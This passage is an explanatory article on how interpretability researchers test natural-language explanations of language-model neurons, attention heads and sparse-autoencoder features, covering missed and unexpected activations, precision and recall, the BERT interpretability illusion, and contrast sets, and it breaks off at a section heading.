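# Searching for counterexamples to a proposed explanation of a language-model component

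## What an explanation of a component claims and what would contradict it

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes a piece of text and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. An automatic training process sets the billions of numbers inside the model, so nobody decides in advance what any single part is for. Interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards, and they often describe a single part in words, for example "this neuron detects song titles". Such a description is called an explanation, and a short one is also called a label. A counterexample to an explanation is a text on which the part doesn't behave as described.

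Counterexamples matter because other work builds on the explanations. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a component labelled "harmful requests". If the component responds to only some harmful requests, a researcher who studies it learns how the model handles those requests, but may mistake this for how the model handles harmful requests in general.

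### Neurons, attention heads and learned features

Most of today's language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads from this list and adds its results back to it. Attention layers move information between token positions, while multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately and hold about two thirds of the model's parameters (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*).

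A neuron is a unit of an MLP layer. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a function that turns negative values into zero or something close to it. The result is the neuron's activation on that token. An attention head is a unit of an attention layer. At each token, it gives a weight to every earlier token and copies information mainly from those with the largest weights. A head outputs a list of numbers, so researchers have to choose a single number to serve as its activation if they want one, such as the weight on a particular earlier token.

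Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, which makes them harder to describe. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One likely cause is superposition: the model has more properties to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each property by a combination of neurons, and each neuron takes part in many combinations.

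Bricken and colleagues also show that training can favour polysemantic neurons even without superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and meets four equally common inputs A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. Training lowers the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict A's token with certainty, but on the other three inputs it can do no better than give each of their tokens a probability of 1/3. The loss is then ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model can give the correct token a probability of 1/2 on every input, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires on both A and B over one that fires only on A.

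Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find cleaner units. An SAE is a second network, which researchers train on the internal state of the first. Write x for the list of numbers at some point in the model. For each of its features i, the SAE computes

f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i),

where w_i and b_i are learned values and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds x as a constant plus the sum of f_i × d_i over all features, where d_i is the direction that belongs to feature i. Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the f_i, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The number f_i is the feature's activation. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a commercial model of the company Anthropic. On average fewer than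 300 features were active on any one token. The method reduces polysemanticity without removing it: Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, report that many SAE features still respond to several distinct patterns.

A component here is a neuron, an attention head or an SAE feature that has its own explanation. It fires on a text when its activation exceeds a stated threshold, often zero, on at least one token.

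### From top-activating examples to a label

A researcher usually runs a large collection of texts through the model, records the component's activation on every token and keeps the texts where the activation is highest, called the top-activating examples. A person then reads them and names what they have in common. In a simple case from *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a feature that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" has something to do with typos.

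Kim and colleagues put the typical SAE at 16,384 to 262,144 features, which is too many to read by hand, so a language model, called the explainer, usually names them. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Later pipelines follow the same outline. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) instructs the explainer to state in one or two sentences what "concept, pattern, or behavior" a feature detects, and in one experiment gives it ten texts drawn from the hundred with the highest activations. Han and colleagues use GPT-5 and start from the top ten texts, but their system then tests the first guess.

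Top-activating examples are unrepresentative because they come only from the upper end of the component's activation range. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest activations are nearly all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also activates more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. Someone who read only the top examples would write too narrow a label.

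The error can be much larger for a polysemantic component. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to compound terms such as "prime factors" and found many that seemed to distinguish the term almost perfectly from similar ones. The same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases when tested on a wider range of text. For one of these neurons, in a model with 70 million parameters, they searched 10 billion tokens for the highest activations, and 16 of the top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 examples would have had no reason to suspect that the neuron also fired on so many other phrases. Researchers had already seen this problem with neurons in the older model BERT.

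### The claim, stated exactly

To test an explanation, one has to decide what it commits its author to. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, propose a strict reading. Let E be the explanation and S(E) the set of all strings that fit it. Let Q be a set of test inputs and a(q) the component's activation on input q. Then the explanation amounts to this claim:

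for every q in Q, a(q) > 0 if and only if q belongs to S(E).

An "if and only if" explanation combines two claims. The first is that the component fires on every test input that fits the explanation. An input that fits but doesn't make the component fire refutes this claim and is called a missed activation. The second is that the component fires on no other input, which is refuted by an unexpected activation, where the component fires on an input that doesn't fit. No other kind of counterexample is possible under this reading, because an input either fits or doesn't, and the component either fires or doesn't.

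Huang and colleagues give examples of missed and unexpected activations from a GPT-2 XL neuron that GPT-4 had explained as "days of the week". The neuron fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping. It also fired unexpectedly in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

S(E) is usually infinite. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" covers both "2001" and "the year before 2002". A tester therefore uses a finite subset, perhaps just the four numerals, and adds strings that should not activate the component, such as "pizza" or "$5.75". The result applies only to the strings tested.

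The wording of the explanation can also leave S(E) unclear. One of GPT-4's explanations reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which doesn't make clear whether a neuron's failure to activate on a question mark counts as a missed activation. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of the explanations in the OpenAI dataset. They doubt that ordinary language is precise enough and suggest a formal medium such as a programming language. If the explanation stays in English, a tester has to decide how to interpret it before looking at the activations, because otherwise almost any awkward result can be dismissed as a borderline case.

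The activation threshold also affects which tokens count as counterexamples. Bricken and colleagues studied an SAE feature for Arabic script, a convenient concept because a program can recognise the characters. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. The share was 25% among tokens where the feature was barely active and 98% among those with an activation above 5. Raising the threshold from zero to 5 would therefore remove most of the activations on other text, but the feature would also miss more Arabic script. It already missed some with the threshold at zero. In a random sample, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic-script feature fired in exactly those places.

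"If and only if" is a stronger claim than the explainers made. OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with well-scoring explanations and said that these account for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". The stronger standard is more reasonable for explanations as others use them, because a bare label such as "days of the week" doesn't show that it applies only to the strongest activations.

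The claim also concerns only the inputs that activate the component. A neuron that fires on full stops, an example from OpenAI, could be raising the probability of a capital letter or counting sentences, and the same explanation of when it fires would fit both. To find out what a component does to the output, researchers have to change its activation and observe what the model produces, which Huang and colleagues treat as a separate test.

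### Precision and recall

A single counterexample refutes the strict version of an explanation, but almost every explanation has counterexamples, so researchers count them. In an invented example, a tester runs 200 texts, 50 of which mention a day of the week, through a model with a neuron labeled "days of the week".

| | Neuron fires | Neuron silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text fits the explanation | 40 | 10 (missed activations) | 50 |
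| Text does not fit | 20 (unexpected activations) | 130 | 150 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Precision is the share of fitting texts on which the neuron fires, here 40 out of 50, or 0.80, and every missed activation lowers it. Recall is the share of activating texts that fit the explanation, here 40 out of 60, or about 0.67, and every unexpected activation lowers it. Many papers combine the two into the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which here is about 0.73.

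Neither measure uses the 130 texts that do not fit the explanation and leave the neuron silent. This is an advantage, because counting such texts can make a poor explanation look accurate. Plain accuracy, the share of all texts for which the explanation correctly predicts whether the neuron fires, is 170 out of 200, or 85%, but an explanation that fits no text at all would reach 70%. For a component that fires on one text in a thousand, that empty explanation would be 99.9% accurate.

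An explanation that is too broad lowers precision by predicting activations that don't occur (missed activations), while one that is too narrow lowers recall by failing to predict activations that do occur (unexpected activations). *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that fires on pictures of pets and a test set of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" has a recall of 1, because everything that makes the neuron fire is an animal, but a precision of only 0.5. "Dog" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.67, because the cat also makes the neuron fire. Only "pet" scores 1 on both. A polysemantic component also produces unexpected activations when the explanation names just one of the things it responds to.

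Language models seem especially prone to writing explanations that are too broad. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, identify this as a general fault of automatic explanations, along with neglect of polysemanticity. Han and colleagues give an example from the public database Neuronpedia, which described a feature as a detector of English negative contractions with "n't". When they tested it, the feature fired on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't".

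Some of these papers use "precision" and "recall" with opposite meanings. Huang and colleagues treat the explanation as a prediction about the component. Gurnee and colleagues treat the neuron as a predictor of whether a property is present in the text, which swaps the two measures.

| Quantity | Huang and colleagues; Oikarinen and colleagues | Gurnee and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
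| Of the texts that fit, the share on which the component fires | precision | recall | sensitivity |
| Of the texts on which the component fires, the share that fit | recall | precision | specificity |

The names of the errors also switch meaning between papers. Huang and colleagues use "Type I error" for a case where the explanation predicts firing but the neuron doesn't fire, and "Type II error" for firing that the explanation did not predict. In statistics, a Type I error is a false positive. But in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) use "false positive" for text without reasoning that makes a supposed reasoning feature fire, which Huang and colleagues would count as a Type II error. The terms "missed activation" and "unexpected activation" avoid this confusion because they describe what the component did.

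### Why random texts rarely expose a wrong explanation

OpenAI checked each explanation by having GPT-4 guess the neuron's activations on a few texts from the explanation alone. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the true values. According to Huang and colleagues, there were ten texts, five with top activations and five drawn at random. They use a small example to show that such a check may catch few errors.

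Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong, so a test set with equal numbers of each year would give it a precision of 0.5. Now score it on ten texts. The five top-activating ones all contain "2000", where the explanation predicts firing and the neuron fires. The five random ones expose the error only if at least one of them contains "2001". If 1% of all texts contain it, a single random text lacks it with probability 0.99, and all five lack it with probability 0.99^5, about 0.951. The chance of catching the error is

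1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9%. About nineteen times out of twenty the wrong explanation gets a perfect score.

A tester needs 299 random texts for a 95% chance of including at least one with "2001" if the string occurs in one text in 100, and about 30,000 if it occurs in one in 10,000. Far fewer are needed if the tester samples only sentences that fit the explanation. If "2000" and "2001" are equally likely in those sentences, the chance that at least one of five contains "2001" is 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%.

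Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness in a broader experiment on vision and language models. They took the correct concept for each neuron and marked random extra inputs as fitting it, until the concept covered twice as many inputs. A useful score should drop after this change. Correlation dropped for 99.9% of the neurons when it was computed over a uniform sample, but for only 60% when half the sample was the inputs that activated the neuron most and the other half was random.

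High scores and frequent missed activations can occur together. Tian and colleagues took 1,347 SAE features whose explanations had scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, and had a language model write new texts similar to each feature's activating examples. Of these, 82 features fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. When Huang and colleagues tested 300 of OpenAI's best-scoring explanations on inputs chosen to reveal both kinds of error, average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50.

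A random sample can also miss unexpected activations. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that identified research paper titles with an F1 score above 0.95 when the comparison texts were random. In raw counts, however, paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which are too rare in random text to affect the score. The researchers had the same difficulty with a neuron that appears to respond to French. If it had a second trigger that was rare enough, no random sample or summary statistic would reveal it, so they recommend reading the neuron's top-activating examples in collections expected to contain little French.

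## The same BERT neurons read on four text collections

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained mainly to fill in missing words. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the same BERT neurons on four text collections and found that a neuron's apparent meaning often depended on the collection. For example, the Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about what a song means. The Wikipedia passages that most activated it described historical events and gave dates, and the sentences from novels shared a different pattern.

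Someone who had only the Quora questions would have labelled the neuron "questions about the meaning of songs", with ten examples that supported the label and none that contradicted it. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the neuron seems to represent one simple concept but encodes something far more complicated.

The neuron's activation on a given sentence is the same whichever collection the sentence comes from. Only the sentences that rank in the top ten differ, so the dataset determines which part of the neuron's behaviour a reader sees. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, concludes from such work that a fixed set of neurons encodes different information depending on the input dataset. That is easy to misread as saying that the neurons themselves change between datasets.

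### How the study worked

The four collections, which held 624,712 sentences in total, were Quora questions, a question-answering dataset built from Wikipedia passages, Wikipedia itself, and novels. BERT turned each sentence into one vector of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each position in the vector as a neuron. For a given neuron and collection, they took the ten sentences with the highest activation and asked annotators whether the ten shared a pattern. Any single common property counted, including sentence length or similar wording.

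The researchers used two other kinds of sentence set for comparison. For the first, they replaced the neuron with a random direction. If x is the sentence vector and r is a list of 768 random weights, the activation in that direction is r · x. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The second kind was ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators did not know which kind of set they were reading.

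| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Sets with a pattern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| Highest activation in a random direction | 33 | 27 | 82% |
| Random choice | 29 | 4 | 14% |

These sets were spread over the four collections. When annotators read the same neurons on all four, they found about 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. A neuron with the same single meaning in all four collections would have had one pattern. The maximum was four, but some sets have no recognisable pattern. If annotators found a pattern in 80% of sets here too, four sets would yield about 3.2 patterns, counting repeats, so finding 2.5 distinct ones means that patterns seldom recurred from one collection to another.

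### What the random directions imply

Annotators found a common theme in the ten top-activating examples as often for random directions, which have no special role in the model, as for neurons. A theme alone is therefore no reason to think that a neuron is a meaningful unit. The samples were small, so the study could have missed a real difference of up to about 20 percentage points between neurons and random directions, but annotators were far more likely to find a pattern in either kind of set than in ten random sentences.

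An invented example shows how a random direction can produce such tidy results. Suppose each sentence's vector has only two numbers, x and y, and sentences on the same subject have vectors that lie close together. The neuron's activation is x, and the random direction gives 0.6x + 0.8y.

| Group of sentences | x (the neuron) | y | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora: meaning of songs | 5 | 1 | 3.8 |
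| Quora: career advice | 2 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Wikipedia: dated events | 4 | 8 | 8.8 |
| Wikipedia: rivers | 2 | 10 | 9.2 |

The neuron's top examples are about songs on Quora and dated events on Wikipedia. The random direction's top examples are about career advice on Quora and rivers on Wikipedia. All four lists look coherent because the group furthest along a direction fills the whole list. This can happen even if the model doesn't use x to represent songs.

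### Three proposed causes

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that the illusion arises from differences between the collections, the arrangement of sentences in BERT's space, and mistakes by annotators.

Common text collections each cover only a narrow part of the English sentences people could write, and these parts barely overlap. In a two-dimensional map of the sentence vectors, the sentences grouped by collection. A linear classifier, which can only draw flat boundaries through the space, also identified each vector's collection with high accuracy. When a direction passes through the regions of several collections, the sentences farthest along it therefore differ from one collection to the next.

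Separate regions explain why the theme changes between collections, but they would not by themselves make the top ten sentences resemble one another. That also requires similar sentences to lie close together within a region, as they do in the invented example. The paper supports this with a measure of closeness it calls a locality score. This closeness explains why the lists are coherent, including those from random directions.

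Annotators also see patterns that aren't there, as they did in 14% of the sets of random sentences. But this error is too small to explain the main result. Suppose they report a pattern in 14% of the sets that have none and never overlook a real one. If s is the share of neuron sets with a real pattern, then s + 0.14 × (1 − s) = 0.80, which gives s ≈ 0.77, so roughly three quarters of the neuron sets would still have a real pattern.

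### Local, dataset-level and global concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues sort the concepts a reader might find into three types. A local concept belongs to a cluster of similar sentences at the far end of a direction. If questions about songs have the highest activations, for example, we can't infer anything about sentences with middling ones. A dataset-level concept becomes steadily more common as the activation rises, but only within one collection, while a global concept does so in every collection. The label "this neuron detects song titles" normally suggests a global concept, but we can't distinguish the three types using only the top-activating examples from one collection.

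To look for global concepts, the researchers divided each collection's sentences into five groups from lowest to highest activation and counted how often a given word appeared in each group. They checked whether the word's frequency rose at every step from the lowest group to the highest, or fell at every step. The trend was unbroken in all four collections for 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, including pairs whose trend rose in one collection and fell in another. The frequency rose in all four collections for 0.8% of pairs and fell in all four for another 0.8%, so about 1.6% had the same trend in every collection.

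Whether 1.6% is a lot depends on what chance would produce. Five groups can come in 5! = 120 orders, so if a word's frequency has nothing to do with the activation, any one order has a probability of 1/120. One order rises throughout and one falls throughout, which gives an unbroken trend a probability of 2/120, or 1.7%. The paper mentions this figure in a footnote, and it looks uncomfortably close to the observed 1.9%. But it applies to a single collection. The probability of the same trend in all four is

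2 × (1/120)^4 ≈ 0.00000001,

or about one in 100 million. With 768 neurons and 10,000 words there would be 7.7 million pairs, and chance would be expected to produce less than one such case. (This ignores ties, which are common for rare words.) The direction of the trends also matches too often for chance. If each collection's trend were equally likely to rise or fall, only 2 of the 16 combinations, or 12.5%, would agree throughout. In the study about five in six did.

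So some directions carry information that holds across collections, as the paper also concludes. The number of neurons with a global concept is harder to determine. Most words are unrelated to most concepts, so the share of neuron-word pairs with a shared trend would be small even if every neuron had a global concept. A shared trend can also be incidental. If a neuron's activation rises with sentence length, "the" may become more frequent at higher activations in every collection, even though the neuron has nothing to do with the word.

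### How far the result reaches

The study's "neurons" are coordinates of a single output vector for a whole sentence, unlike the MLP neurons that most later explanations describe. No function sets their negative values to zero. An MLP neuron or SAE feature passes through such a function, which can lead the model to use that unit differently from a random direction. The study's similar results for neurons and random directions may therefore not hold for MLP neurons or SAE features. Later researchers can also usually see which token made a component fire, whereas each coordinate of a sentence vector has only one value for the whole sentence.

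Another study suggests that single BERT neurons are poor candidates for short labels. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) used numerical optimisation to construct inputs that strongly activate one neuron, then compared them with the vectors of real words. These inputs generally did not correspond to words. An input came close to a word only when it was optimised for 250 to 450 neurons together.

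A more serious doubt is whether the top ten sentences in each collection activate the neuron strongly. Every collection has a top ten, even if the neuron barely responds to anything in it. Suppose song questions activate neuron 221 at 5 to 6 and no Wikipedia sentence activates it above 1. With a threshold of 3, the dated events would not count as unexpected activations, so they would not be counterexamples to the label "questions about the meaning of songs".

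Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the ranges of the top-ten activations from different collections overlapped in 38% of cases, which they offer as a sign that the activation values are similar. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one collection had lower activations than all ten from the other. Some of those gaps may be small, but a change of theme contradicts an explanation only when the activations are comparable. A tester can check this by applying one threshold to all the collections.

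As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, weak activations often have a looser theme than strong ones, even within a single collection. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a text classifier in which one SAE feature activates most strongly on nuclear weapons and more weakly on international conflict in general. Another activates most strongly on the Space Shuttle and more weakly on the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise and on "shuttle" in a text unrelated to space. In a collection that never mentions nuclear weapons, the first feature would look like a detector of international conflict, a label that fits its weaker activations but misses what drives the strongest.

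Later papers describe the BERT result in two ways. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review, treats it as dataset bias, which can mislead annotators even when the examples are real text. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes it to subtle polysemanticity. The two accounts are compatible, since a collection may contain only one of the things that a polysemantic neuron responds to. But polysemanticity suggests that the neuron responds to each of these things separately, and the result for random directions shows that coherent lists can appear without such separate responses. Strong activations on several unrelated themes, measured against one threshold, would be better evidence of polysemanticity.

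The term "interpretability illusion" has since acquired other meanings. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* uses it for misleading results that arise when researchers overwrite part of a model's internal state. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition would also cover good explanations. The only one of these later uses close to the BERT case is in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), which applies the term to simplified versions of a model that match the original on familiar data but less well on new kinds of data.

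### Would a more diverse collection be enough?

The BERT study recommends testing an explanation on several datasets. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which describes an automatic method for explaining neurons, gives the same advice. *Position* (2026) argues that, in interpretability generally, researchers can get an illusion of understanding if they check an explanation only on the kind of data that produced it, and that data from elsewhere is a natural stress test.

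Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, give two reasons why their work may avoid the problem. First, they study "next-token neurons", whose output weights closely match a single token, so that a high activation makes the model more likely to predict that token. They argue that such a neuron probably behaves more consistently across contexts than the general neurons in the BERT study. Second, they take their texts from the Pile, a large collection of code, books, academic writing and other sources. From 10,000 texts, they chose the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly. Across 50 pairs of a neuron and an attention head, every set of texts came from at least two parts of the Pile, with an average of 4.3.

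The first reason is partly sound, because a neuron's output weights are the same whatever text a researcher feeds the model. But it doesn't apply to the explanations of attention heads, which are the paper's main aim. In GPT-2 Small, one head helps activate a neuron for the word "then", and GPT-4 explained the head as responding to shell scripts, a kind of computer code. A collection of novels would not reveal this, because it would contain no shell scripts. The explanations were also rather weak predictors, with an average score in GPT-2 Large of 0.575 on a scale where guessing gives about 0.5. The test texts again came from the Pile.

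A diverse collection does not guarantee a diverse top ten either. Merging the two collections in the invented example above would fill the neuron's top ten with examples about songs, which have an activation of 5, and leave out the dated events, which have an activation of 4. The reader would get one explanation instead of two, and would have less warning that something was wrong. Neo and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text, and they leave activations below the top range to future work. A tester can reduce the risk by taking the top examples from each source separately and comparing their values.

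Collecting more text of the same kind describes a neuron more accurately on that kind of text, but may not show what it does on other kinds. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes neurons in an image model using 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 pictures from one source, and the descriptions become more accurate as the number grows. For most of the scores it studies, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, so a hundred times more data cuts the error to about a tenth. A million more Quora questions would give a better account of what a neuron does on Quora, but they might still contain no dated historical events.

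### The same test on SAE features

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* comes closest to repeating the BERT test on current components. It examines about 250 SAE features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. A language model wrote a separate explanation of each feature from the Pile, the web-text collection C4, Wikipedia and computer code, using 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each collection. The results varied widely between features, as three examples show.

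| Collection | Feature 4081, Apertus-8B | Feature 63699, Apertus-8B | Feature 7223, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | titles and headings | headings and introductions | bacterial species |
| C4 | the end of a phrase | physical properties of objects | diseases, viruses and bacteria |
| Wikipedia | passive constructions with "by" | who said or believed something | diseases and medical conditions |
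| Code | comments in assembly language | assembly language | computer viruses |

For feature 7223, the extra collections improve the explanation. "Bacterial species" is too narrow, and the computer viruses suggest that the feature covers infection in a broad sense. The four explanations of feature 4081 share no obvious concept, and neither do the four of feature 63699. Yet all four for feature 63699 scored between 0.68 and 0.82 on a correlation test like OpenAI's, so a researcher with only one collection could not have seen the problem from the score.

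On code, two unrelated features received nearly the same explanation, and so did a third, feature 3070 of Pythia-160M, which on the Pile seemed to concern descriptions of products and technical processes. This overlap between the columns suggests that the explainer may have been describing what the code passages looked like rather than what made the features fire. That resembles the first cause in the BERT study, where the passages a component picks out share a theme because the whole collection does.

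Explanations would vary somewhat even within one collection, because different examples can lead to different explanations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measures this variation by drawing examples from one collection several times and scoring how similar the resulting explanations are in meaning.

| What changed between explanations | Average similarity, Pythia-160M | Average similarity, Apertus-8B |
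|---|---|---|
| Only the wording (paraphrases) | 0.942 | 0.949 |
| The examples, from the same collection | 0.892 | 0.878 |
| The collection | 0.840 | 0.824 |

Changing the collection altered the explanations more than drawing new examples did, as one would expect from the BERT study. The differences look small because even unrelated explanations score high on this similarity measure. The average similarity is 0.814 for the explanations of feature 4081 and 0.836 for those of feature 63699. The average Apertus feature falls between them, at 0.824. Judging by this measure, explanations that have little in common are quite normal when the collection changes.

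A feature that scores worse on Wikipedia may specialise in something rare there rather than have several meanings, and 258 of the Pythia features fired on at least one Pile passage, against 215 on Wikipedia. But specialisation can't easily explain why the scores were also inconsistent between the Pile and C4, which the paper treats as similar general web text. The ten best-scoring features on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped no more than chance would produce. Part of the disagreement between collections is therefore noise from the choice of examples, and a tester needs repeated draws from one collection to judge how much.

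*DUNE* (2026) gives three examples of ordinary neurons from a small version of Google's Gemma 3. One responds to both web styling and conversational prose, and another to chemical, biological and software-related passages. The third responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, though its explanation scored 0.93 on an automated test. *DUNE* did not compare separate collections, but the third neuron would probably look like a mathematics detector in scientific papers and like something else in novels.

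Even a clear difference between collections leaves the cause uncertain. Quora questions and Wikipedia passages differ in subject, sentence form and length, and neuron 221 might depend on any of these. To find out which, a researcher has to change one property of a text and hold the rest fixed, as a later study did with languages and scripts.

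## Contrast sets that change one property of the text

A contrast set is a group of texts that differ in only one chosen property. It can show which of the properties shared by a component's top-activating examples makes the component fire.

### Building a contrast set

A tester starts by listing what the top-activating examples have in common, such as topic, particular words, sentence form, language, script, length and the position of the activating token. They then take one example and change one of these properties while keeping the rest the same. Before running the model, they write down whether the explanation predicts that the component will fire on each text.

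The explanation determines which properties of the text must stay fixed. In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a description as a hypothesis and ask testers to preserve the properties that should make no difference if the description is correct. For example, a feature for the past tense should still fire when "walked" becomes "wrote", but a feature for the word "walked" need not.

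The component should stop firing when an edit removes the property named in the explanation, and keep firing when an edit changes only something the explanation doesn't mention.

In an invented example, a feature has the label "questions about the meaning of songs" and counts as firing above an activation of 3.

| Text | What changed | Prediction | Activation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the meaning of the song "Imagine"? | nothing | fires | 5.4 | as predicted |
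| What is the song "Imagine" about? | wording | fires | 0 | missed activation |
| What is the meaning of the painting "Guernica"? | kind of work | silent | 5.1 | unexpected activation |
| Who wrote the song "Imagine"? | what the question asks | silent | 0 | as predicted |
| The meaning of the song "Imagine" is unclear. | sentence form | silent | 4.7 | unexpected activation |

The label is wrong about three of the five texts. The feature fired on every text with the phrase "the meaning of" and on no other, whether or not the text was a question or mentioned a song. "The phrase 'the meaning of'" would be a better explanation, but the tester thought of it after seeing these results, so it needs to be tested on new texts. If it is right, the feature will fire on "I looked up the meaning of the word" but not on "What does this song mean?" The tester should also repeat the edits with other songs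 and paintings, because replacing "Imagine" with "Guernica" changed the title as well as the kind of work.

Changing one property at a time can still mislead. Suppose a component fires on any text that contains either the word "song" or a title in quotation marks. If a text contains both, the component keeps firing when the tester deletes either one, so neither property seems to matter unless the tester also deletes both. Testing every combination of four yes-or-no properties takes 2^4 = 16 versions of each text.

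### Minimal pairs in linguistics and in tests of language systems

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, which are two words that differ in one sound and in meaning, such as "pat" and "bat". *BLiMP* (2019) applies the idea to whole sentences. It contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, and tests whether a language model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

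*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) extended the pair of texts to a set. The researchers took items from ten existing tests of language systems and made small edits that usually changed the right answer, for example by turning a true caption about two dogs into a false one about three. On one reading test, a system scored 79.9 on the original items and 54.2 on the edited ones. The researchers also checked how people did on four of the tests. People did about as well on the edited items as on the originals in three of them, and about seven points worse in the fourth.

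Gardner and colleagues recommend listing in advance the phenomena to test and writing the edits without looking at a model's answers, since otherwise the set becomes skewed towards one model's quirks. Someone who only wants a single counterexample to an explanation can ignore the second recommendation and watch the activations while editing, but the explanation will then fail on a larger share of the texts than if the edits were written blind.

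### Minimal pairs against "knowledge neurons"

In 2022 researchers proposed that a language model stores a fact, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada, in two to five MLP neurons. They found these "knowledge neurons" by raising each neuron's activation from zero to its actual value and estimating how much this contributed to the probability of the right answer. When they set these neurons to zero, the right answer became less probable.

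Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search method to grammar instead of facts. They used *BLiMP* pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, the search picked out a singular neuron for "this" and "that" and a plural neuron for "these" and "those". It found the plural neuron for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% with "that".

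The search finds neurons for a rule of grammar much as it does for facts, so its selection of a neuron is poor evidence that the neuron stores a fact. The small number of neurons is also weak evidence, because the method adjusts its cut-off until between two and five remain. However, the grammar neurons are not the ones from the original work, so the experiment undermines the argument for fact-storing neurons without showing what the original neurons do.

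Niu and colleagues then asked whether the plural neuron represents grammatical number. Words like "these" and "several" require a plural noun and also often appear next to one, so grammar and co-occurrence vary together. "Scattered" separates the two, since it usually appears with plurals but can also describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". When the researchers set the plural neuron to zero, "scattered" became significantly less probable, which a purely grammatical explanation doesn't predict. They conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together. Words that require a plural lost more probability than words like "scattered", but this doesn't favour the grammatical explanation, because those words also appear with plurals most often.

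The neuron had limited influence, since setting the chosen neurons to zero reversed the model's preference for the grammatical word in at most 5.2% of the test items.

### The coffee feature that fires on coffins

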